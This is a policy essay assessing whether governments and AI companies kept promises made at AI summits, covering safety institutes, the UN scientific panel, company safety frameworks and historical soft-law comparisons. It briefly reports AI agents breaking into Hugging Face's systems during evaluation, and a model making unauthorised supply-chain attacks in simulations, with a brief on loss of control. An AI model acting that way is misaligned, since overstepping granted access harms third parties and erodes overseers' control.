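Several of these bodies no longer have "safety" in their names. Days after the Paris summit of February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and shifted its focus away from bias and free speech towards crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to be the industry's main contact in government and to assess risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

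The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as a refocusing of the group's priorities. About two weeks earlier, Australia had announced an institute with "safety" in its name.

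The British institute kept testing frontier models under its new name. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. But AISI still depends on developers for access. At Bletchley, companies offered to cooperate voluntarily, and governments did not promise to compel them. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from developers and fine them. Those powers come from the AI Act, which the EU was already negotiating before the summit.

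The American government has recently intervened much more than its institute's voluntary mandate would suggest. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their cyber capabilities.

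This resembles the state-led testing of new models before release that governments agreed to at Bletchley. If compliance only means that conduct matches the promise, the United States complied. But its stated concern was national security, and the same administration has declined to sign several AI safety texts, so the 2023 promise probably had little to do with its conduct.

### The network's work

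In Seoul, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of institutes, and ten members held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later. At the meeting, NIST, the American standards agency, announced the results of a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The members ran another joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025.

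The Seoul ministers had also planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. In July 2026, 26 months later, the network finished its first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting a model to show its full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. The guidance covers the settings evaluators use because two institutes might, for example, give the same model different scores if one let it run for longer.

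This work is useful but modest. No developer has to follow the guidance, and most of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul do not belong to the network. Some of the cooperation would probably have happened without the declaration. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (May 2024) noted that several institutes had already announced partnerships with each other. The network still gave these partnerships a larger membership and regular meetings, and the United States has remained a member under an administration suspicious of international AI governance.

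### The missed deadline on thresholds

The Seoul ministers' most demanding plan was to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the French summit. One such risk was a model that could give a terrorist group meaningful help with a biological weapon. The ministers called this plan an "ambition" in their statement, which is included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

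The British government described the plan more firmly. In its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Some groundwork took place in 2024, when the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds and the network's joint statement covered how to assess risk. But governments brought no joint proposals to Paris. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three policy statements that countries considered there: one on economic development and the environment, one on labour, and one on military AI. None set thresholds for frontier models.

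The French hosts had given the Paris summit a broader agenda than Seoul's. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had since changed government, and Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris meeting. Governments may also have felt less urgency because 16 companies had promised to publish their own thresholds by the same date. The task was also hard because a threshold is useful only if something happens when a model crosses it, so governments would have had to agree on when a company might have to stop.

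A government that missed its own deadline could argue that it broke no promise, since the ministers had only stated an ambition. The plan seems to have lapsed. In November 2026 nine governments signed the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands publishes as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security". They credited the companies' Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork but didn't mention the ministers' plan.

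Much the same happened to a broader list of ideas from Bletchley. In the chair's summary, the UK government recorded suggestions that governments might:

- give voluntary commitments a legal basis
- require proof that a model is safe before its release
- test models early in their training
- set standards for how often a model may fail.

Participants agreed to return to these four ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. The Seoul ministers took up thresholds, which were part of the discussion about proof of safety. The Paris statement included none of the four. Britain wrote the summary alone, though, so other participants may not have felt committed to the list.

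### The UN panel and dialogue

The Global Digital Compact committed UN members to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but set no date for either. The General Assembly settled the terms of both on 26 August 2025, eleven months after adopting the Compact.

The panel has 40 members. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he now leads or co-leads both main international assessments of AI. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. It warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

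The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with about 1,500 delegates, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. It was a forum for discussion and produced no rules for states. Participants urged a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua also reported that the second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

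The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also responded to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the panel published a brief on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control. The brief gives governments without a testing institute an independent assessment of a serious incident, but the panel can't make a company or a government act on it.

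The UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI are the best examples of promises that made a difference. No government would have created a UN panel alone, and diplomats spent months working out the details because the Global Digital Compact required it. Still, it is hard to separate the Compact's influence from what the states involved already wanted. A UN advisory body had already recommended both the panel and the dialogue, and the governments that wanted them got them into the Compact. Those governments might have won a vote in the General Assembly without it, though probably later.

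### Is there anything to check in the New Delhi declaration?

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) commits governments to very little. In the official text, they "take note" of seven initiatives, including a charter on access to AI and a playbook on infrastructure, and "recognize" a few more. Nothing has a deadline. The closest thing to a promise is that the signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. An outsider could check in a year or two whether the initiatives exist, but governments did not promise to build or use any of them.

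The signatories only took note of the charter, as a voluntary framework, but some descriptions make the declaration sound stronger. For example, *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, presents the charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access" to basic AI resources.

Governments and organisations kept signing after the summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 signatories when the declaration came out. The embassy's list has 89, including Russia and Iran, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, gives 91.

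### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

The British and American governments did not sign the Paris statement of February 2025, apparently for opposite reasons. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. But it said it agreed with much of the declaration, and Downing Street denied it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

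The United States gave no official reason, the Law Gazette noted, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry and that policies for growth should come before safety. Britain seems to have found the text too weak, while the United States seems to have disliked any international regulation of AI.

Britain's later conduct makes its explanation less convincing. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance and national security. The United States endorsed that one too, which suggests that Britain's main concern in Paris may have been to avoid signing without its ally. In November 2026 Britain, under a new prime minister, signed another declaration in Paris, although the United States did not.

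Since 2025 the United States has endorsed the vague New Delhi text and stayed in the technical network, but it has declined to back the second scientific report or sign the more demanding Paris declaration of November 2026. It seems consistently willing to take part when doing so requires little of it or helps with its own testing, but not when others might use a text to argue for regulation.

### Are promises to meet easier to keep than promises to limit?

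Governments kept seven of the nine promises in the ledger. Five of those were to create a body, publish a report or hold a meeting, and two were to do technical work, on testing and on guidelines. Governments partly kept a promise to discuss stricter policies and missed the only promise to work out a limit on AI.

A sceptic would expect this pattern, but it is weak evidence. There were five promises to organise something and one to set a limit, so a single failure falling at random would have hit the limit one time in six. The cases also aren't independent, since Britain was behind both the scientific report and the first summit. Three of the five promises that governments kept had no deadline, so governments could not have been late. The United States and China also promised to hold an exchange on AI in November 2026 and appear to have missed it, which is a counterexample.

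Still, there are good reasons to think the pattern is real. One willing government can pay for a secretariat or host a summit even if the others do little. A threshold needs agreement from nearly every government, and each knows that the result could slow down its own companies. A new body also employs officials who want it to survive, whereas nobody's job depended on finishing the thresholds. The officials' interest may be why the network continued after the word "safety" went out of fashion.

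The type of promise matters less than what governments must give up to keep it. UN members might have found it much harder to create a panel that could inspect laboratories, although that too would have been a promise to create a body.

### What defenders and critics make of the summits

Defenders value the summits for bringing in more countries. The Asia Group argues that the New Delhi declaration's non-binding form made it easier for a wide range of states to help shape norms on AI. This is true to an extent, since Seoul's leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories. But signing a list of voluntary initiatives does more to include a country in meetings than to give it influence over how anyone builds AI.

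The case that summits work as deadlines is stronger. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society bodies, gives an example from its own work in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. At the Paris summit it identified a gap in how to define reliable checks on AI, then spent a year on the problem and released a report in New Delhi. The dates on which governments announced their safety institutes suggest that ministers also treat summits as deadlines.

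Critics mostly point to a lack of accountability. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group, complains that the New Delhi summit produced principles with no means of enforcing them. It wanted the UN dialogue to add measurable indicators and transparency rules. Fortune likewise found few binding commitments at the summit, though it considered the summit strong on investment. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (2026), Chandrasekhar and Ávila object that poorer countries are still offering their resources and populations to help others expand AI.

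Some of the disagreement is about what the summits are for. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes New Delhi's move away from risk as intentional, because India wanted to talk about access, growth and control over its own technology instead. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed an earlier shift away from AI safety, though they found the Paris summit disappointing. Anyone who shares these priorities may see the later summits as an improvement on Bletchley.

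The critics have the stronger case if the standard is what governments set out to do in 2023. The summits produced a respected scientific report and helped connect a group of competent testing institutes, both of which are worth having. Governments now know much more about the risks than they did at Bletchley, but they have not agreed on what level of risk would be too high, which the Seoul ministers had hoped to settle by February 2025.

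## Did companies do what they signed at leaders' meetings?

In Seoul, ministers planned joint proposals on thresholds for severe risk, and 16 AI companies promised to write their own thresholds by the same date. Company pledges like this are as voluntary as the governments' declarations, so they all score low on obligation. But most are more specific than the declarations, and outside researchers have checked some of them company by company. It is too soon for a similar check on the developers that signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

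### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House assigned nobody to monitor the commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

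The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The last column of the table suggests why some averages could be misleading.

| Commitment | Average score | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Little, because the commitment itself requires publication |
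| Research risks to society | 55% | Very vague wording, such as "protecting children" |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Companies may share it in confidence |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Companies may keep their tests private |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Vague wording |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Little, because a reward scheme has to be public |
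| Protect model weights | 17% | Companies have good reasons for secrecy |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. (Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% in their text but 100% in a chart, and the higher figure would raise the average to 23%.)

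These scores don't show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. A company might guard its weights well but not publish its defences, because describing them could help a thief. Some of the companies also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect.

Secrecy can't fully explain the low scores, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough about their security to score 67%, so the others could probably have said more. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of them probably had no scheme that covered their AI models.

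The study cannot show what the pledge caused because it has no scores for these companies from before they signed, and none for companies that never signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Their automated search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, so a practice that began before the pledge could still have earned a point. The 53% average therefore measures visible compliance, and the pledge's effect on behaviour could be much smaller.

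### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more precise than the White House text. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The most important clauses, graded in the table, are all low on obligation and delegation.

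| Clause | Verb | Precision | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025 | Undertake | Moderate | The company decides what to call a safety framework |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Will | Moderate | The company chooses the thresholds |
| Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Commit | Moderate | The company judges the risks and the safeguards |
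| Explain later changes of approach, with reasons | Will | Moderate | No required level of detail |

The clause on publication comes close to a high grade because it sets a date and anyone can check whether a document exists. But readers have disagreed about whether two signatories complied. IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests frontier models, puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appears to count both as breaking the promise.

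The clause on not developing or deploying a model is the toughest promise in any of the summit texts. A company that declared a model too dangerous under its own rules and released it anyway would clearly have broken it. But the company sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so an outsider could rarely prove a breach. The text also applies only to frontier models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models lag behind could claim to have no frontier models.

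Delegation is low because the text gives no outside body a role. Companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their risks and compliance.

### Who published a framework?

Ten of the original 16 signatories seem to have met the deadline, counting xAI, which published only a draft, on the day the French summit opened. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the signatories three days before the summit (MLex, 2025). Magic already had a framework, and Nvidia published one.

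By May 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The number was still 12 in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026).

The promise probably changed what some companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise could have prompted at most nine of the 12. Six of those nine companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published in early February 2025, just before the deadline, and that timing is unlikely to be chance. Some might have written a framework later anyway, especially as laws in the European Union and California now require one from some developers. But the promise seems to have determined when at least a few companies published.

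The deadline had no visible effect once it had passed. The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracked the commitments publicly and announced in a press release (EIN Presswire, 2025) that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. METR and others also published lists of the companies that had no framework. This publicity does not seem to have persuaded any of those companies to publish one in the 16 months after May 2025. No government had given these groups any authority, and no bank or regulator was acting on their lists.

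The six companies with no framework are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

The six signatories that published no framework include all three Chinese ones, but nationality can't be the whole explanation, since the other three are French, American and Emirati. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the deadline, which excuses missing it but not their failure to publish since. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The commitments have therefore produced no public framework from any Chinese developer. This matters because the American frameworks would achieve less if Chinese models of similar ability had no comparable limits.

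### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

A company could publish a framework on time and still leave out its most important parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025.

| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
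| Included conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Included conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Included all three | 6 |

The last row comes from comparing METR's lists. The six companies are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include most of the leading Western developers, so the commitments cover a larger share of frontier AI development than six out of 20.

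METR records only whether a framework contains an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how firm and detailed each framework was on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

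These scores are low, but the standard is very demanding. AI companies have been writing such documents for only a few years, while airlines have had decades. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a better guide to what was feasible. Most of the companies could therefore have done much better without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work for SaferAI, which helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework. They also publish their reasons for every score.

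The frameworks are especially weak on the two central promises of the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no test for what is meaningful. No company scored above 50% on having a clear policy to halt development when its safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances.

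OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the option to weaken safeguards in response to competitors' actions. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. That argument may be right, but the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do.

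Having a framework is also weak evidence that a company follows it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to share its evaluations. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework of February 2025. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. A company that writes its own limits can also remove them, as xAI did here, though it could reply that the draft never bound it.

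### How the frameworks changed

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain what they changed and why. A company that loosens its framework therefore hasn't necessarily broken its promise, but it probably has if it doesn't explain the change.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, looking for changes that affected what a commitment covered, when it applied or how strong it was. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to just under half.

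Zhu then checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions explained what had changed. For 64% of the changes, the company did not identify which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the first, stricter test, they failed to disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

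Three examples show what this looks like in practice:

- Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.
- Anthropic made 86 significant changes when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening promises to act alone, but did not identify 58 of the changes individually.
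- xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear breach of the Seoul text.

Anthropic was also the only company to publish marked-up copies showing every edit. It did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since staff who write a summary may simply be more eager to describe what is new.

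The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for all the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more about its direction, so the finding that most existing commitments became weaker is more reliable than the 64% figure.

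### A deadline or a reporting system?

By comparison, the G7's Hiroshima code had no deadline, but it later gained the OECD's reporting system. Twenty organisations had reported through it by September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms.

| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | 20 named companies | No company signed the code |
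| Deadline | February 2025 | None in the code |
| Official collector of reports | None | OECD |
| What companies publish | Their own rules, in their own format | Answers to a standard questionnaire |
| Result | 12 frameworks | 20 reports by September 2025 |
| If a company publishes nothing | It has broken its promise | It has broken no promise |

The OECD's questionnaire has seven parts. Companies describe how they identify risks, how they manage them and protect their systems, and what they publish about their models. They also report on internal oversight and incidents, the labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and work in the public interest. Because companies answer the same questions, their responses are easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which range from short statements to long technical policies.

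In their answers to the OECD, companies mostly describe their current practice. A company can report that it tests models for dangerous abilities without saying what result would stop a release, whereas the Seoul commitments require it to set a threshold. The OECD publishes the reports but does not inspect the companies or grade their answers, so it could publish a misleading report.

The 12 Seoul frameworks and the 20 Hiroshima reports measure different things. Of the 20 companies that had promised under the Seoul commitments to publish a framework, 12 did. Hiroshima has no such total, because any organisation could volunteer a report and none had to. Companies with something good to describe were presumably the most willing to take part. The reporting system probably led some of them to write down practices they had never published in one place, but it put little pressure on companies that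 preferred to stay out.

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the OECD's reporting system lets outsiders verify a company's account of itself. A combined system would have been stronger if it had named signatories, a deadline, standard questions and a body that could check some of the answers. The OECD opened its system in the same month as the Seoul deadline, so governments could have asked the Seoul signatories to report through it.

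### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a new set of commitments with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

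The accord originally had no deadlines. Companies agreed on five at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment | Due | Precision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Moderate | No minimum size or powers |
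| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Moderate | No date for finishing an audit |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Moderate | The timeline could be very long |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Low | No common minimum |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Moderate | Companies only "aim" to do this |

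The dates raise the accord's overall grade for precision from low to moderate. Obligation is still low. Delegation is low for every promise except the one to hire an auditor, which gets a moderate grade because an outsider would examine the company. That moderate grade is generous, since each company hires its own auditor.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls the rules on auditors a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is a good one. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company could promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence.

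If the auditors compare a company's conduct only with its current framework, they will miss any promise the company has already weakened, as Zhu points out. They could avoid this by starting from the version in force when the company signed the accord and asking about every change since.

By 6 December 2026 the companies had agreed to the dates, but no deadline had passed, so it was too early to judge compliance. Once the deadlines pass, the companies' earlier promises will help show whether those that complied also changed their behaviour. All six (SpaceX through xAI) had already promised in Seoul to assign people and resources to safety, so an internal team may be nothing new. Anthropic had also committed by May 2025 to commission outside reviews of whether it follows its framework. If it hires an auditor by the end of December, it will have complied without changing its plans much. Hiring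 an auditor would be better evidence of influence at a company that had never promised to let an outsider check its work.

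## Do vague declarations lead to binding rules or take their place?

Some of what companies promised in Seoul is now a legal duty in the European Union and California. But many declarations have led to no law, and some may have given governments an excuse not to write one.

### Why leaders choose vague texts

A vague text isn't always a treaty that failed. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that soft law is sometimes a step towards a treaty, but "often it is preferable on its own terms". Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise the reasons that Abbott and Snidal give for choosing it:

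- Binding rules restrict what a government can do in areas it considers its own business, such as security.
- Governments may not know enough about a problem to fix a rule, and a loose text lets them learn first.
- Officials bargain harder and for longer over words that will bind them, especially when there are many states or some stand to lose much more than others.
- Treaties usually need approval at home. In the United States that can mean two-thirds of the Senate, whereas a president can endorse a declaration the same afternoon.

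All four reasons apply to frontier AI, but they have different implications for whether a firm rule follows. If governments chose a vague text because they were uncertain, better evidence should make them more willing to accept a firm rule. More evidence may not help if they were protecting their sovereignty, or if a rule would burden some of them much more than others.

### The two arguments, step by step

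The case for declarations as stepping stones has four premises:

1. A declaration gives officials from different countries shared terms, such as "frontier AI" and "safety framework".
2. It brings the same officials back to further meetings, where they can work out details.
3. Legislators and campaigners can cite it at home, because their own government has endorsed it.
4. These advantages make a binding rule more likely, or bring it sooner, than if leaders had signed nothing.

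The case for declarations as substitutes starts from politics at home:

1. Leaders come under pressure to act on a risk.
2. Signing a declaration relieves some of that pressure at very little cost.
3. Opponents of regulation can then argue that the voluntary approach needs time to work.
4. A binding rule therefore arrives later than it would have done without the declaration, or never.

The two arguments differ only in their last premises, both of which depend on what would have happened without the declaration. A declaration could also help legislators in one country while giving ministers in another a reason to wait.

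The lack of a treaty is weak evidence that a declaration delayed one. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, see soft law as a "second-best substitute" that governments create after talks on hard law have failed. If they are right, soft law will be common where treaties are missing, even if it has never delayed a treaty.

### Ozone, human rights and forests

| Text | Legally binding? | Binding rules that followed | Time taken |
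|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Yes | Montreal Protocol | 2 years |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | No | European Convention on Human Rights | 2 years |
| | | Two United Nations covenants | 18 years to adopt, 27 to enter into force |
| Forest principles, 1992 | No | No global forest treaty | None after 34 years |

The ozone agreements are the usual example of a vague text leading to stricter rules. Abbott and colleagues describe most of the Vienna Convention's commitments as general or even hortatory. The convention set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. Because the convention was a treaty, the case can't show that non-binding texts become binding.

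Both the scientific evidence and the position of the largest CFC producer changed in those two years. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and its industry did not want restrictions that foreign competitors escaped.

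The Vienna meeting still helped. Negotiators who could not agree on limits passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to hold workshops and call a conference on a protocol, if possible in 1987. This gave them a task and a target date, which they met. The convention's legal force can't explain this, because the convention only entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol.

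Eleanor Roosevelt, who had led the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, told the UN General Assembly that it was not a treaty and did not claim to state legal obligations. On the day it adopted the declaration, the Assembly also asked for further work on a binding covenant. Western and Soviet-bloc governments then argued for years about which rights to include, and in 1952 the Assembly decided to split the covenant in two.

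A smaller group of Western European governments moved much faster. They signed their own convention in November 1950, described it as a first step towards enforcing rights in the Universal Declaration, and later added a court. According to Abbott and colleagues, several countries also wrote the declaration into their constitutions, and it contributed to customary law. This fairly strongly supports the idea that a vague text gives later drafters shared terms.

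The United States is a better example for the argument that declarations take the place of binding rules. It voted for the declaration in 1948 but ratified the covenant on civil and political rights only in 1992, and it has never ratified the one on economic and social rights. However, many senators in the early 1950s opposed any human rights treaty, so the declaration probably isn't why the country stayed out.

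At their 1990 summit in Houston, the G7 leaders called for a global forest treaty by 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that forests were a national resource, and that countries that had cleared their own forests should not restrict how others used theirs. At the Rio conference in 1992, governments settled for a statement of principles, which included each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources.

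Abbott and colleagues classify the forest principles as precise, which seems generous given how much the principles leave to each country. The follow-up was weaker than in Vienna. Governments decided to keep the principles "under assessment" but set no date for negotiating a treaty. They then discussed forests in three successive UN bodies and in 2007 produced another non-binding text.

So governments had shared terms and regular meetings for 15 years without getting any closer to a treaty. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2005) argues that they set up the last of the three bodies, the UN Forum on Forests, to look as if they were acting, and deliberately gave it no power. This is about the best evidence there is for the substitute argument, but it concerns the forum more than the principles, which came after Malaysia and India had blocked the treaty.

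Binding rules on timber eventually came from countries that import it. The United States banned trade in illegally logged wood in 2008, and a similar European law took effect in 2013. Neither law needed the consent of the countries that had blocked the treaty.

In each case, the obstacle to agreement predicts the outcome better than the wording of the text does. Governments in Vienna disagreed partly because the science was unsettled, and the science later improved. In Rio they disagreed about sovereignty and money, and further meetings did not resolve those disagreements.

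### One sentence between rivals

A vague declaration can also be useful as a signal to a rival, even if no law follows from it. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement committed neither country to removing any missiles. The Soviet stockpile was still growing, and the United States deployed a new long-range missile the following year.

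The joint statement was informative because each government had given the other reason to doubt it. Soviet military writers had discussed how to win a nuclear war, and in 1982 the press reported on an American planning document about how to prevail in one. Reagan had already said the same thing on his own that year. When Gorbachev joined him, both leaders publicly contradicted some of their own strategists. A more precise promise, such as not planning to fight a nuclear war, would have required new war plans, which neither military would have accepted in a two-day meeting.

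In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. The sentence deserves little credit for this, because talks on those missiles had begun in 1981 and Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to want a deal. The sentence was probably an early sign of a change already happening.

The later use of the same words supports this view. The five main nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated them in January 2022, when the sentence was already a familiar formula that any of the five could endorse without giving anything up. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

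By this standard, China's agreement in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons had some value as a signal, because China had resisted saying so. If China repeated the statement at every summit, the United States would learn less from it each time.

### From Seoul to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 provide the clearest test in AI. Three sets of rules now cover many of the same topics.

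The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

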